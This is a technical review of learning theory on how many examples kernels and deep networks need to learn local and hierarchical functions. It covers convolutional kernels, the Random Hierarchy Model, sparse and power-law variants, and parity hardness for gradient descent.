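Suppose the target applies the same random function g to every patch of t adjacent inputs and adds up the results. The student is a one-layer kernel with patches of s inputs. If g has r derivatives and s is at least t, the error falls as

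P^(−2r/s),

unless the target is much smoother than the student's kernel assumes. The noiseless rate for a generic function is P^(−2r/d), so the patch size has replaced the number of inputs. In the main experiments of Favero and colleagues, r is 1/2 and β is therefore 1/s. With patches of three inputs, halving the error takes 8 times as many examples, whatever d is. A fully connected kernel on nine inputs needs 512 times as many.

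The rate follows from the kernel's eigenfunctions, each of which has a weight called an eigenvalue. With P noiseless examples, kernel regression learns roughly the P eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues, and the error is the part of the target made up of the remaining eigenfunctions. Here the eigenfunctions are waves, and lower-frequency waves have larger eigenvalues. A patch of s inputs has about ω^s waves with frequencies up to ω, so P examples are enough to learn frequencies up to about P^(1/s). A function with r derivatives has about ω^(−2r) of its variance above frequency ω, so the error falls as about P^(−2r/s). With 1,000 examples, a student with patches of three inputs learns frequencies up to about 10, while a fully connected student with nine inputs learns them only up to about 2.

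This also explains why β depends on the student's patch size and not the teacher's. If the student's patches are too large, the target contains only some of the waves on those patches, but the kernel doesn't depend on which ones, so it still has to cover them all. If the patches are too small, the student cannot represent the target, and the error levels off above zero.

The rule about the top P eigenfunctions comes from the replica method of statistical physics, which is not rigorous in general. Simulations agreed with the rule even with a few hundred examples. Favero and colleagues also analysed a ridge penalty that shrinks as P grows, using a different unproved assumption. For patches of three inputs, this gives a β just under 1/8 instead of 1/3, again independent of d. On CIFAR-10, the error of local kernels fell faster when the patches were smaller.

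Weight sharing has a much smaller effect, because it leaves β unchanged. A student without it has to learn g separately at each of N positions, so it needs N times as many examples to reach any given error. A fully connected student also needs more examples, but by a factor that grows as the error shrinks. This again supports Poggio and colleagues' emphasis on locality.

### Weight sharing in networks that learn features

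The same factor of N appears outside the kernel regime. In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) considered inputs with N positions, each with a large number D of features. The target applies one unit to the patch at every position and sums the results. They compared convolutional students with locally connected ones, which have the same patches but separate weights at every position. If the positions are uncorrelated, both students go through exactly the same sequence of errors, but the convolutional one does so N times faster because its shared filter receives gradient contributions from all N positions instead of one.

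Patches that are too large increase the number of examples needed much less here than in the kernel regime. In Mori and Weber's numerical solutions, a convolutional student needs on the order of D examples if its patches match the target's, and D log D if they are larger. When they are larger, the target's filter fits into the student's patch in several places, and training first settles on a symmetrical compromise between them. Training leaves this compromise once small random asymmetries in the initial weights have grown, which takes a time proportional to log D. After that, the network sets the unneeded weights to zero, which a fixed kernel cannot do. The target is fairly simple, however, because it depends on only one projection of each patch.

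Neighbouring positions in real images are correlated, which can reduce the benefit of sharing weights. With noisy labels, the convolutional student makes similar errors at correlated positions, so the errors add up instead of partly cancelling. For six positions, a correlation of 0.5 and a small learning rate, Mori and Weber's formulas give it a long-run error about 3.2 times that of the locally connected student. If each student uses its own best learning rate, the locally connected one has the lower error in short training runs and the convolutional one has the lower error in long runs.

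### Deep kernels adapt to the size of the parts

A one-layer kernel can learn only sums over patches, and someone has to choose the patch size in advance. Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart (2023), in *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?*, showed that deep convolutional kernels have neither limitation. They studied very wide networks with no pooling and with patches that do not overlap, so the connections form a tree like the one in the eight-input example. A small network with both simplifications, trained in the ordinary way, reached 53% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62% for the standard version.

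Take the case where each first-layer patch is a pair of inputs. The theory scales every pair to length 1, so only its angle matters, and d inputs amount to A = d/2 angles. The eigenfunctions divide into one sector per hidden layer. In the first sector they are waves in a single pair of inputs, in the second they are waves in a group of four, and in the last they involve the whole input. A wave of frequency ω in a group with a angles has an eigenvalue of about

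ω^(−1−a).

In a fully connected kernel, every wave of this frequency has an eigenvalue of about ω^(−1−A), however few inputs the wave depends on. With eight inputs, a wave of frequency 10 that depends on only one pair has an eigenvalue of about 1/100 in the convolutional kernel and 1/100,000 in the fully connected one, so the convolutional kernel learns it from far fewer examples.

How local a function is depends on the smallest branch of the tree that contains all its relevant inputs. The inputs x1 to x4 form a branch with two angles. The inputs x4 and x5 are neighbours but belong to different halves of the tree, so a function of these two counts as a function of the whole input. The effect also requires units whose activation function has a corner, such as ReLUs, in the later layers. It disappears if those layers are polynomial, as in several of Bietti's kernels.

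Now suppose the target has r derivatives and is a sum of functions that each depend on one branch with a angles. Counting eigenfunctions as before gives

β = 2r/(1 + a) × (1 + A)/A.

As d grows, the second factor approaches 1 and β approaches 2r/(1 + a), which does not depend on d. If the target depends on the whole input, then a = A and β is only 2r/A. The table shows both cases for r = 1/2.

| Each term of the target depends on | β, d = 8 | Examples to halve the error, d = 8 | β, d = 64 | Examples to halve the error, d = 64 |
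|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of inputs | 0.63 | 3 times as many | 0.52 | 4 times as many |
| One group of four | 0.42 | 5 times as many | 0.34 | 8 times as many |
| All inputs | 0.25 | 16 times as many | 0.03 | 4 billion times as many |

The same student achieves all these rates without information about the group size. A fully connected kernel has the exponent in the last row for all three targets.

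With noisy labels and the best ridge penalty, Cagnetta and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error that does not rely on the replica method. Its exponent is

β = 2r(1 + A) / [2r(1 + A) + (1 + a)A].

For d = 64, r = 1 and a target made of functions of pairs, the bound gives an error of 0.01 with about 9,000 examples, ignoring constants. The corresponding figure is 1,000 for a one-layer kernel with the right patch size and 10^34 for a fully connected kernel. Not knowing the size of the parts therefore multiplies the number of examples by about nine, which is far less than the increase from ignoring locality.

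The experiments used up to 8,192 training examples. A student with three hidden layers learned targets from teachers with one, two and three hidden layers, and the error fell at the predicted rates. The predictions also held for patches of three inputs, for overlapping patches, and for inputs drawn from a cube or a normal distribution. In tests on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as planes and cars, deep convolutional kernels had the lowest error, while shallow convolutional and fully connected kernels had the highest.

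### Targets that depend on every input

The last row of the table counts against the hierarchical explanation. Its target came from a deep convolutional kernel with the same tree as the student, so the student had the right architecture, but it still learned at a rate set by d.

A better learning method would not help. Cagnetta and colleagues considered a target computed by a very wide deep convolutional network with random weights. The output of such a network is a Gaussian process with a known kernel, and the best possible way to learn it is kernel regression with that same kernel. A random ReLU network produces functions with r = 3/2, so no method can achieve an exponent better than

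β = 3/A.

With 64 inputs, halving the error takes about 1,600 times as many examples, and with 1,024 inputs it takes more than 10^51 times as many. This result is better supported than the other replica estimates because Favero and colleagues cite an older theorem proving that the estimated error is a lower limit when teacher and student are the same.

Cagnetta and colleagues conclude that these networks are "excellent students", because they adapt to local tasks, but "bad teachers", because the functions they generate are too rich for any method to learn efficiently in high dimension. Depth and locality in the architecture are therefore not enough to make a task easy. Real images are evidently learnable, so these functions are a poor model of them.

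A very wide network lacks the bottleneck of the eight-input tree, in which h11 reduces x1 and x2 to a single number. Thousands of units receive x1 and x2, and together they can pass on almost everything about the pair. The next layer can combine this with equally detailed information about x3 and x4. So although the connections form the same tree, the function at the top can be nearly as complicated as a generic function of all the inputs. This applies to networks with random weights, and a trained network of the same width may well compute something much simpler.

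### Trees with one number per node

Poggio and Mhaskar's class does have this bottleneck, and Schmidt-Hieber's ideal learner needs relatively few examples to learn functions in that class. In their 2023 paper, Cagnetta and colleagues left open whether a practical method can match this. They mention preliminary results, without showing them, in which deep convolutional kernels failed to learn trees of random scalar functions efficiently. This fits Giordano and colleagues' finding that Gaussian processes learn compositions more slowly than the best possible method. Cagnetta and colleagues did not know whether a kernel that matched the tree more closely would succeed, or whether a network could do better by learning features.

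Kernels may fail because a tree function generally depends on all its inputs jointly, so much of it lies in the kernel's last sector. The bottleneck distinguishes the function among the waves in that sector, but the kernel's eigenvalues are fixed before training and do not reflect this. A network that learns features could in principle find the output of h11 first and then treat it as a single input to the next level.

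Results from 2025 and 2026 show that feature learning can make this kind of difference. In *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025), Dandi, Pesce and colleagues studied a target that reduces d inputs to √d projections, combines polynomials of these projections into a single number, and applies a smooth function to that number. The table gives the approximate number of examples each method needs, ignoring constants.

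| Method | Examples | For d = 1,000 | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | d² | 1,000,000 | The quadratic part of the target |
| One hidden layer | d^1.5 | 32,000 | A cubic approximation in the projections |
| Two hidden layers | d^1.5 | 32,000 | The whole target |

The network with two hidden layers learns the projections first and then the single number, which leaves only a function of one variable to learn. Dandi and colleagues proved this for a related class of targets and a modified procedure that trains one layer at a time. Simulations with more ordinary training broadly agreed. Because the projections mix all the inputs, this is evidence for depth and feature learning but not for locality.

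A simpler tree function is the product x1x2x3x4 of four out of 30 inputs, each −1 or 1. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) reports that with 10,000 examples, a fully connected kernel did no better than chance on this target, while an ordinary network with one hidden layer had an error below one in a million. The kernel needs on the order of 30⁴ = 810,000 examples. But a local kernel would also help here because the four inputs are adjacent. By Misiakiewicz and Mei's count, a one-layer kernel with patches of four inputs needs only about 30 × 4³ = 1,920 examples. The advantage of learning features would be clearer if the four inputs were scattered, because the network could still find them but no patch would contain them all.

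The same paper describes a case where feature learning fails. Telgarsky's zigzag, which applies the tent map L times, is a chain of constituent functions with one input each. A fully connected kernel needs at least on the order of 4^L examples to learn it, while an ideal learner needs at most about L⁴, up to logarithms. For L = 12, those bounds are roughly 17 million and 21,000. But from about L = 5, every trained network ended up predicting the target's average, despite changes to the architecture and the training method.

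Daniely (2026) proved in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* that gradient descent can learn much deeper hierarchies if the training data also include labels for the intermediate levels. None of these results covers Poggio and Mhaskar's general class of trees with smooth constituent functions when the training data contain only the inputs and the final output.

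## The Random Hierarchy Model: counting the labelled examples a deep network needs

Using symbols instead of numbers makes it easier to study whether gradient descent can learn a tree function from its inputs and final output alone. In 2023 Cagnetta and colleagues introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar that expands a class label into a string of symbols. A network has to infer the label from the string. Because the grammar is artificial, they could vary the number of levels, rules or classes separately and count how many labelled examples a network needed.

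### Generating one example by hand

The model has n_c classes and L levels of symbols, with v symbols on each level. Every class, and every symbol above the bottom level, has m expansions, each an ordered group of s symbols from the level below. The expansions are chosen at random before any data are generated, and no two classes, or two symbols on the same level, can share one.

The model generates an example by picking a class at random and replacing it with one of its m expansions, also chosen at random. It then does the same for each of the resulting symbols, level by level. After L rounds this gives a string of d = s^L symbols.

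In an example with s = 2, v = n_c = 8, m = 4 and L = 3, the classes are eight colours, the top-level symbols are A to H, the middle-level symbols are a to h, and the input symbols are the digits 1 to 8. Suppose green can expand to CF, AA, GB or EH, and we draw CF. The remaining expansions might go as follows.

| Level | Symbols |
|---|---|
| Class | green |
| Top | C F |
| Middle | b h a b |
| Input | 5 2 7 7 1 4 6 3 |

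The symbol b occurs twice here, once as 52 and once as 63. These pairs are synonyms because they stand for the same higher-level symbol. The learner receives the string 52771463 and the label green. The two middle rows are latents, which are not in the training data.

Generating this string took seven choices, each among four expansions, so each class has 4^7 = 16,384 strings and the whole grammar has 131,072. With six levels, a string has 64 inputs and takes 63 choices to generate, and the grammar has about 7 × 10^38 strings.

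Since no expansion has two parents, the label is a function of the inputs, and its tree has the same shape as the eight-input function at the start of this report. Each node turns two symbols into one of eight, a bottleneck that very wide random networks lack. The rules on a level are the same at every position, which suits a network with shared weights. However, each constituent function is a random table with no smoothness to exploit, so the pairs 52 and 53 can have unrelated parents.

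### How many examples the networks needed

Cagnetta and colleagues first trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer. They used grammars with L = s = 2 and v = n_c = m, which have four inputs and v^4 possible strings. The number of examples needed to bring the test error below 70% of chance level grew in proportion to v^4. These shallow networks therefore needed a fixed fraction of the strings the grammar can produce. If the same holds for deeper grammars, the number of examples grows exponentially with d.

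That last step is an extrapolation, because the experiment varied v and kept d at four. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, describe the gap between deep and shallow networks as a conjecture based on numerical results and heuristic arguments. They prove the deep-network side of it, showing that a deep network trained layer by layer can learn efficiently.

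For the deep networks, Cagnetta and colleagues mainly used convolutional networks whose connections match the grammar's tree. Each of the L hidden layers combines non-overlapping groups of s neighbours, and a linear output layer follows. They scaled the weights so that even very wide networks learn features, and trained on P distinct strings until the networks fitted them almost perfectly. Each reported result is an average over ten grammars.

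The test error stayed near chance as P increased and then dropped steeply. Let P* be the training set size at which it falls below a tenth of the chance level. With eight classes, chance is an error of 87.5%, so P* marks an error of just under 9%. The measurements followed

P* ≈ n_c m^L.

This law does not contain v, so a larger vocabulary alone does not make the task harder. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed the dependence on m, L and n_c in separate experiments. In one, with v = 256, m = 23 and two levels, P* grew in proportion to the number of classes.

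Deep fully connected networks followed the same law with an extra factor of about s^L, which equals d. Their depth made little difference as long as it was at least L. The table gives the predictions for the example grammar, ignoring constants.

| Levels L | Inputs d | Possible strings | Examples, convolutional network | Examples, deep fully connected network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 131,072 | 512 | 4,096 |
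| 6 | 64 | 7 × 10^38 | 32,768 | 2.1 million |

A fully connected network has to learn which inputs belong together, but in this model that raises the number of labelled examples it needs by only a factor of d. For the kernels in the previous two sections, a design without patches could be exponentially worse. A deep enough network that learns features can apparently find the local groups itself, so building locality into the architecture is useful here but not essential.

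### Converting the law to a power of d

A string of d inputs has L = ln d / ln s levels, so m^L equals d^(ln m / ln s). With s = 2 and m = 4, the exponent is 2 and the law becomes P* ≈ 8d², so doubling the input length requires four times as many examples. Because the number of examples grows only polynomially with d, the deep networks avoid the curse of dimensionality.

The exponent depends on m, so the number of examples can still be impractically large even though it is polynomial in d. With 32 expansions per symbol instead of four (which requires a vocabulary of at least 32), the law becomes 8d^5, and the 64-input task would need almost nine billion examples. In this model, hierarchy makes a task practical to learn only if each symbol has few synonyms or the tree has few levels.

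### The lazy regime

Deep networks with a matching architecture still needed feature learning. Cagnetta and colleagues repeated the experiment with infinitely wide convolutional networks in the lazy regime, again with L = s = 2 and v = n_c = m. They calculated the networks' kernel exactly and trained a classifier with it to convergence. The test error did not go to zero even when the training set contained nearly all of the v^4 possible strings.

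With small training sets, the lazy and the feature-learning networks had similar errors. A convolutional kernel can also use correlations between single patches and the label to guess somewhat better than chance. But it cannot replace a pair of inputs with the symbol above it in the hierarchy and then work with that symbol.

The two sets of networks had the same connections, so this comparison is cleaner than those on CIFAR-10, but it covers only four inputs. The evidence that kernels get exponentially worse with d in this model is again indirect.

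### Deriving n_c·m^L

The law comes from counting how often each pair of inputs occurs in each class. In the example, 52 and 63 are both expansions of b. Once b is in place, the choice between them is random and doesn't depend on the class. If 18% of the strings that start with 52 are green, then so are 18% of those that start with 63. Pairs with different parents usually have different percentages. A learner could therefore find the synonyms by counting, without any information about the latents.

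These percentages are all close to 1/n_c, so the differences between them are hard to see in a small sample. Cagnetta and colleagues calculate how large the real differences are, which they call the signal, and how much data it takes to measure them.

Starting from a given class, L choices determine which group of s symbols appears in a given patch, one choice for each level on the way down. There are m^L such routes and mv possible groups, so each group is at the end of m^L/(mv) routes on average. If we treat the routes as independent, the actual number varies around this average by a relative amount of

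signal = (m^L/(mv))^(−1/2).

The noise comes from the finite training set. On average, P/(n_c·m·v) of the examples belong to a given class and have a given group in a given patch. A count of this size has a relative error of

noise = (P/(n_c·m·v))^(−1/2).

The two are equal at P = n_c·m^L because the factor mv cancels, which is also why the vocabulary size v does not appear in the law.

The six-level grammar has 4^6 = 4,096 routes to 32 pairs, or 128 per pair. With P = 32,768 examples, we expect about 128 green examples that start with 52. The random rules typically shift the true figure by about 11, and sampling shifts the observed count by about the same amount, so the signal is only just visible. With four times as many examples, the expected count is 512, the shift due to the rules is about 45, and the sampling error is about 23.

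A longer calculation in the paper's appendix, without the independence assumption, accounts for the correlations between the routes and gives the same result when m and n_c are large.

Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, explain the factor m^L by counting the unlearned rules on the path between the inputs and the label. Each one averages over m synonyms and weakens the correlation between input and label, so detecting that correlation takes m times as many examples. L such rules lie between a bottom-level pair and the label, which gives m^L. Without labels, the network has to predict something other than the class, and the path to that target has a different length.

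The bottom level is therefore the hardest to learn. Once a network can replace 52 and 63 with the same symbol, the remaining task is to learn a grammar with L − 1 levels, which needs m times fewer examples. In the six-level case that is 8,192 examples. A training set large enough for the first level already contains more than that, so all levels should become learnable at about the same training set size.

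### Do networks actually group synonyms?

The calculation shows when synonyms become distinguishable in the data, but a network might solve the task another way. To check, Cagnetta and colleagues measured how much each layer's outputs change in a trained network when synonyms are swapped. They replaced every group on one level with a randomly chosen synonym, for example 52 with 63, and divided the average squared change in the layer's outputs by the average squared difference between its outputs for two unrelated strings. The ratio is near 0 if the swap barely changes the outputs, and near 1 if it changes them as much as switching to an unrelated string would.

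This sensitivity was high for small training sets and dropped close to zero around P = n_c m^L, where the test error also dropped. When P was divided by n_c m^L, the curves for different grammars coincided. With three levels and v = n_c = m = 8, the network became insensitive to swaps of input pairs from the second layer on, and to swaps one level higher from the third. Sensitivity to swaps at every level dropped at about the same training set size, as the calculation predicts.

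The first layer usually can't be invariant to synonym swaps, because it starts by forming weighted sums. In the example grammar, a weighted sum over one pair has 16 weights, one for each of eight symbols in two positions. For the sum to be the same for all four synonyms of every parent, the weights must satisfy 24 equations, which generally have no useful solution.

### What one gradient step does

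To connect the counting argument to training, Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer that receives only the first patch of each string. The input has a separate slot for each possible pair, so a hidden unit h has one weight for the pair 52, another for 63 and so on. All of these weights start at 1. Each unit also has a fixed random output weight a_hc for every class c. After one step of gradient descent, the weight for a pair μ has changed in proportion to

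Σ_c a_hc [ N(μ, c)/P − N(μ)/(n_c P) ],

where N(μ, c) is the number of training examples in class c that start with μ, and N(μ) is the number in all classes together. The bracket is the amount by which the pair is more common in the class than it would be if the classes were equally likely. A single gradient step therefore performs the counting described above. Given enough data, these numbers are the same for synonyms, so every hidden unit responds to them in the same way. In simulations of this small network, the sensitivity to swaps fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around P = n_c m^L, for various values of v, n_c and L.

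The argument covers one step, one patch and one level, and assumes an input format that already separates the pairs. It makes the law plausible for ordinary training, where all layers are trained together, but does not prove it there, though the experiments support it.

It also shows that gradient descent does not use the counts as efficiently as possible. An algorithm can compare two pairs on all n_c class frequencies at once. For grammars in which every group of symbols has a parent and n_c = v, this reduces the number of examples needed to about √n_c·m^L, because the signal adds up over the classes faster than the noise. With eight classes, the number falls by a factor of 2.8. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this with three levels by alternating single gradient steps with a standard clustering algorithm, and the number of examples needed matched the lower prediction. It is not known whether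 a network trained in the ordinary way can achieve the same reduction.

### Weight sharing

In the one-step argument, weight sharing does not change the number of labelled examples needed, even though a six-level string has 32 patches and the same rules apply to all of them. With shared weights, the gradient averages the counts over all 32 patches, which reduces both the noise and the signal by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. The signal shrinks because the routes from the class to different patches go through different random choices. The pair 52 may be unusually common in green strings at the first patch and unusually rare at the last, so averaging partly cancels these differences.

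Weight sharing did help in Mori and Weber's model, because every position there contributes the same signal. Sharing weights thus saves data when a feature is evidence for the same label wherever it appears, and knowing only that the feature has the same meaning everywhere is not enough.

### Removing the correlations

The best evidence that networks rely on these correlations comes from a control experiment. Cagnetta and colleagues built grammars with the same tree but chose the rules so that no single patch gives any information about the class.

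Addition shows how this is possible. Let the symbols on every level be the numbers 0 to 7, and let the parent of two symbols be their sum modulo 8. The label is then the sum of all inputs modulo 8. If we know every input except one, all eight classes are still equally likely. With two symbols instead of eight, this is the parity problem, which is known to be hard for gradient-based methods.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with the matching architecture on such grammars, with s = 2, v = n_c = m, and two or three levels. Test error stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings, especially when v was larger than 2.

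Training failed even though the data contained the necessary information. With v = n_c = m = 4 and three levels, there are 65,536 possible strings and fewer than 2^78 ways to choose the rules. By the calculation used earlier for the 64-input tree, a learner with unlimited time could reach 90% accuracy from 700 examples. The functions are also easy to represent, since every node is a table with 16 entries, so neither approximation nor sample complexity explains the failure.

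The same comparison shows how many extra examples gradient descent needs on the ordinary model. For the six-level example grammar there are at most about 2^850 sets of rules, so 6,000 examples would be enough for a learner with unlimited time, while the law gives 32,768. With 12 levels, the first number only doubles to 12,000, but the law gives 134 million. The law therefore measures how weak the correlations become with depth, while the information needed to specify the grammar grows far more slowly.

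Hierarchical structure is thus not sufficient for learning, even with an architecture that matches it. Learning also requires correlations between symbols and classes. In the Random Hierarchy Model these arise by chance, because random rules make some symbols slightly more common in some classes. Whether the rules behind images and language produce similar correlations is an empirical question that can't be settled using the model alone.

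### Sparse features

In the model, every string has the same tree, no expansion has two possible parents, all m expansions are equally frequent, and the rules are random. Every position also holds an informative symbol, whereas much of a photograph is irrelevant to its label. Later papers have relaxed most of these simplifying assumptions, one or two at a time.

Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, added blanks to the model. Each informative symbol occupies a random position among s_0 + 1 cells, and the other s_0 are blank. A blank produces only blanks at the next level down. With six levels, s = 2 and s_0 = 1, the string has 4,096 positions, of which 64 are informative. Moving a symbol within its cells leaves the label unchanged, much as slightly distorting a drawing doesn't change what it shows.

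With blanks, weight sharing does reduce the number of examples needed. Blanks multiplied that number by (s_0 + 1)^L for a locally connected network, which does not share weights, but by only (s_0 + 1)² for a convolutional network, whatever the number of levels. In the six-level example these factors are 64 and 4. A weight tied to one position receives a blank in most examples and gets no training signal from them, while a shared weight gets input from many positions. This explains the first factor, but Tomasini and Wyart have no explanation for the square in the second.

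Sparsity can nevertheless make a task easier for a given input size. For example, with m = 4 and s = 2, a string of 4,096 positions has a 12-level tree if every position is informative, but a six-level tree if only 64 are, with s_0 = 1. According to Tomasini and Wyart's fitted formula, a locally connected network needs 512 times fewer examples in the sparse case, because the shorter tree reduces the number needed by more than the uninformative positions increase it.

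They also found that networks become insensitive to small shifts and to swapped synonyms at the same training set size, and that the test error falls at that size too. This happens because all shifted versions of a symbol's synonyms have the same correlation with the label, so training groups them together. The same thing happened in standard image architectures such as ResNets and in fully connected networks.

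### Unequal frequencies

In real text, a few words are very common and most are rare. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) gives the expansions on one level unequal frequencies. The k-th most common expansion has probability f_k proportional to k^(−(1+a)), so a smaller a means rare expansions make up more of the data.

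A rare expansion gives the learner fewer examples to count. With as many classes as symbols, the number of training examples needed to learn an expansion with probability f_k is

v m^(L−1) / f_k,

which is the original law when all m expansions are equally likely. For two levels, v = m = 100 and equal frequencies, this is one million. With a = 1, it ranges from about 16,000 for the most common expansion to about 160 million for the rarest.

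The sudden drop in the test error therefore becomes a gradual decline. After a plateau that lasts until roughly P = v m^(L−1), the error falls as

P^(−a/(1+a)).

For a = 1, halving the error takes four times as many examples. Convolutional networks trained on two-level grammars followed these predictions closely, and it made little difference which level had the unequal frequencies. The hierarchy determines how long the error stays on a plateau before it falls at a rate set by the frequencies.

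This version's learning curve looks more like real ones, which usually decline gradually. The exponents of 0.3 to 0.5 measured on ImageNet would correspond to values of a between about 0.4 and 1. But kernel methods and simple memorisation can also produce power laws, so a matching exponent is weak evidence that images have this structure.

Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, studied a related grammar with unequal frequencies, four symbols, 16 inputs and the same rules at every level. Transformers with four layers classified the strings perfectly once they had enough labelled examples. Garnier-Brun and colleagues did not derive a formula for the number of examples needed, and consider one difficult to derive when frequencies are unequal.

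During training, the networks' predictions first resembled those of a procedure that uses only short-range correlations between inputs, and then those of procedures that include more and more levels of the tree. This is compatible with the earlier finding that all levels become learnable at the same training set size, because a network with enough data can still learn them one after another.

### Variable trees and ambiguity

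The fixed tree is probably the least realistic assumption for language. In the Random Hierarchy Model, the first two inputs always belong together, but a reader has to work out where each phrase in a sentence begins and ends. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) let each symbol expand into either two or three symbols, so with L levels a string can have any length from 2^L to 3^L.

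This also introduces ambiguity. One symbol may expand into the string abc, or one symbol may expand into ab and c may start the expansion of another. With enough rules, whole strings can belong to more than one class, so no classifier can be perfect.

Suppose each symbol has m_2 expansions into pairs and m_3 into triples, and that it expands into a pair with probability p_2. Parley and colleagues predict that a deep network needs on the order of

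(2/p_2²)^(L−1) · v · m_3 · m_2^(L−1)

examples. The last three factors resemble the original law, with as many classes as symbols. The first is the price of the variable tree. When pairs and triples are equally likely, it is 8^(L−1). For three levels, v = 8, m_2 = 2 and m_3 = 16, the last three factors give 512, and the first raises this to 32,768.

The formula comes from the branches that are easiest to learn. There are far more triples than pairs, so the correlation with the label is strongest along branches that split into pairs at every level except the last. As L increases, these branches make up a smaller share of the data.

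Parley and colleagues proved that an algorithm based on such correlations recovers the rules when the vocabulary is very large and the correlations are known exactly. They also calculated how many examples are enough to estimate the correlations. They conjectured that deep networks need about the same number, and tested this in three settings. With few rules and little ambiguity, the number should grow as v². With three levels and a quarter of all possible pairs and triples in use, it should grow as v^5. Convolutional networks matched both predictions. In the third setting, strings were often truly ambiguous, and the networks' loss levelled off at the lowest value any classifier can achieve.

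In the low-ambiguity setting, the number of examples transformers needed also grew as predicted, but with a larger constant factor than for convolutional networks. A convolutional network with separate filters for pairs and triples needed the fewest examples, and with three levels its advantage over the transformer was very large. In these tests, building more knowledge of the tree into the network reduced the number of examples needed without changing how that number grew with v.

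All strings in this version still have the same number of levels, whereas sentences in natural language vary in depth because clauses can be nested inside other clauses. How a symbol expands also never depends on its neighbours.

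## When gradient descent provably learns a hierarchy, and when it cannot

Convolutional networks stayed near chance on the addition grammars, even though a small network can represent those functions and a few hundred examples are enough to determine them. Gradient descent fails in the same way on parity, a simpler problem where we can see exactly what it is missing.

### Parity

In the k-parity problem, each of d inputs is −1 or 1, and the label is the product of an unknown subset of k of them. A tree of two-input multiplications computes the label, so the function is hierarchical and easy to represent. But if the inputs are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1, both labels remain equally likely even when all but one of the relevant inputs are known. Every node below the top of the tree multiplies fewer than k relevant inputs, so its output is uncorrelated with the label.

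For k = 5 and d = 128, there are about 265 million ways to choose the relevant inputs, and any two of the resulting functions are uncorrelated. With squared error as the loss, the gradient depends on the choice only through the label's correlations with certain functions set by the network's current weights. For any one of these functions, the squared correlations with all 265 million possible labels add up to at most 1. A typical correlation is therefore at most about 1/16,000, so the gradient is almost the same whichever five inputs are relevant.

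A little noise can hide a difference this small. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *The Implications of Local Correlation on Learning Some Deep Functions*, cite a proof that gradient methods with any noise, even below the computer's rounding error, need a number of updates that grows exponentially with k just to beat guessing. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, likewise show that under limits on noise or memory, deep learning succeeds on random parities if k is fixed and fails if k grows with d.

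The obstacle is specific to learners that depend on correlations. Each example amounts to a linear equation modulo 2, so a program that solves such equations can find the five inputs from little more than 128 examples.

A slight change to the inputs makes this problem learnable. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs on it. When each input was equally likely to be 1 or -1, the network never did better than chance. When each input was 1 with probability 0.6, it learned the function perfectly. The average of each input is then 0.2 instead of 0, and the correlation between a relevant input and the label is the product of the other four averages, 0.2^4 = 0.0016. Detecting a correlation this small takes about 400,000 examples, but irrelevant inputs have no such correlation, so a learner can find the relevant ones one at a time instead of searching through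 265 million combinations.

Adding simpler terms to the target has a similar effect. Danhofer and colleagues give staircase functions as an example, such as x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3. Here x1 correlates with the output even when the inputs are fair. Once the learner has x1, it can find x1x2 by testing only products of x1 with one other input, and it can then find x1x2x3 from x1x2 in the same way. Gradient descent can learn such functions layer by layer in polynomial time.

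### Correlation between the parts and the label

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz turned this observation into a theorem about binary trees of arbitrary two-input logic gates. They assume that the output of every gate that matters predicts the label slightly better than a constant guess does, a condition they call local correlation. If the inputs are also independent, gradient descent learns the whole tree exactly from a number of examples polynomial in d and in the inverse of the weakest correlation.

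The network has a small subnetwork in place of each gate, and training proceeds one level at a time from the bottom, always with the final label as the target. A bottom gate receives two bits, so it has only four possible inputs. Suppose it is an OR gate whose output correlates positively with the label. Training raises the subnetwork's output on the three inputs for which OR is true and lowers it on the fourth, so the subnetwork learns OR even though the data never include the gate's output. If the gate's output has no correlation with the label, training pushes the subnetwork's output towards the same constant on all four inputs, and the subnetwork does not learn the gate.

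The bound on the number of examples is polynomial, but it can be too large to be practical. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019), an earlier version of the work, applies the result to parities of log2 d biased inputs. For d = 1,024, with every input's probability of being 1 at least 0.1 away from 0, 1/2 and 1, the guarantee requires more than 10^21 examples.

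Trees of AND and OR gates have much stronger correlations when the data are generated from the top down. This process chooses the label first, then works down the tree, giving each gate a random input pattern that produces its required output. It is close to the Random Hierarchy Model, since an OR gate that must output "true" has three interchangeable input patterns. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that every correlation in such a tree is at least (2/3)^L, which is about 0.09 for 64 inputs.

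Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's first algorithm of this type, in *A Provably Correct Algorithm for Deep Learning that Actually Works* (2018), was for images. They assume that a coarse picture made of parts such as sky and grass generates a finer one made of edges and textures, and so on down to pixels. The algorithm clusters the patches, trains a small network on the result to predict the label, discards that network's top layer, and repeats these steps on the output. The proof requires each kind of part to have its own pattern of positions at which it is more common in one class than in the other, so the proof fails if a part is equally common in both classes at every position. On CIFAR images, where the assumptions clearly do not hold, the algorithm still performed nearly as well as an ordinary convolutional network without special tuning.

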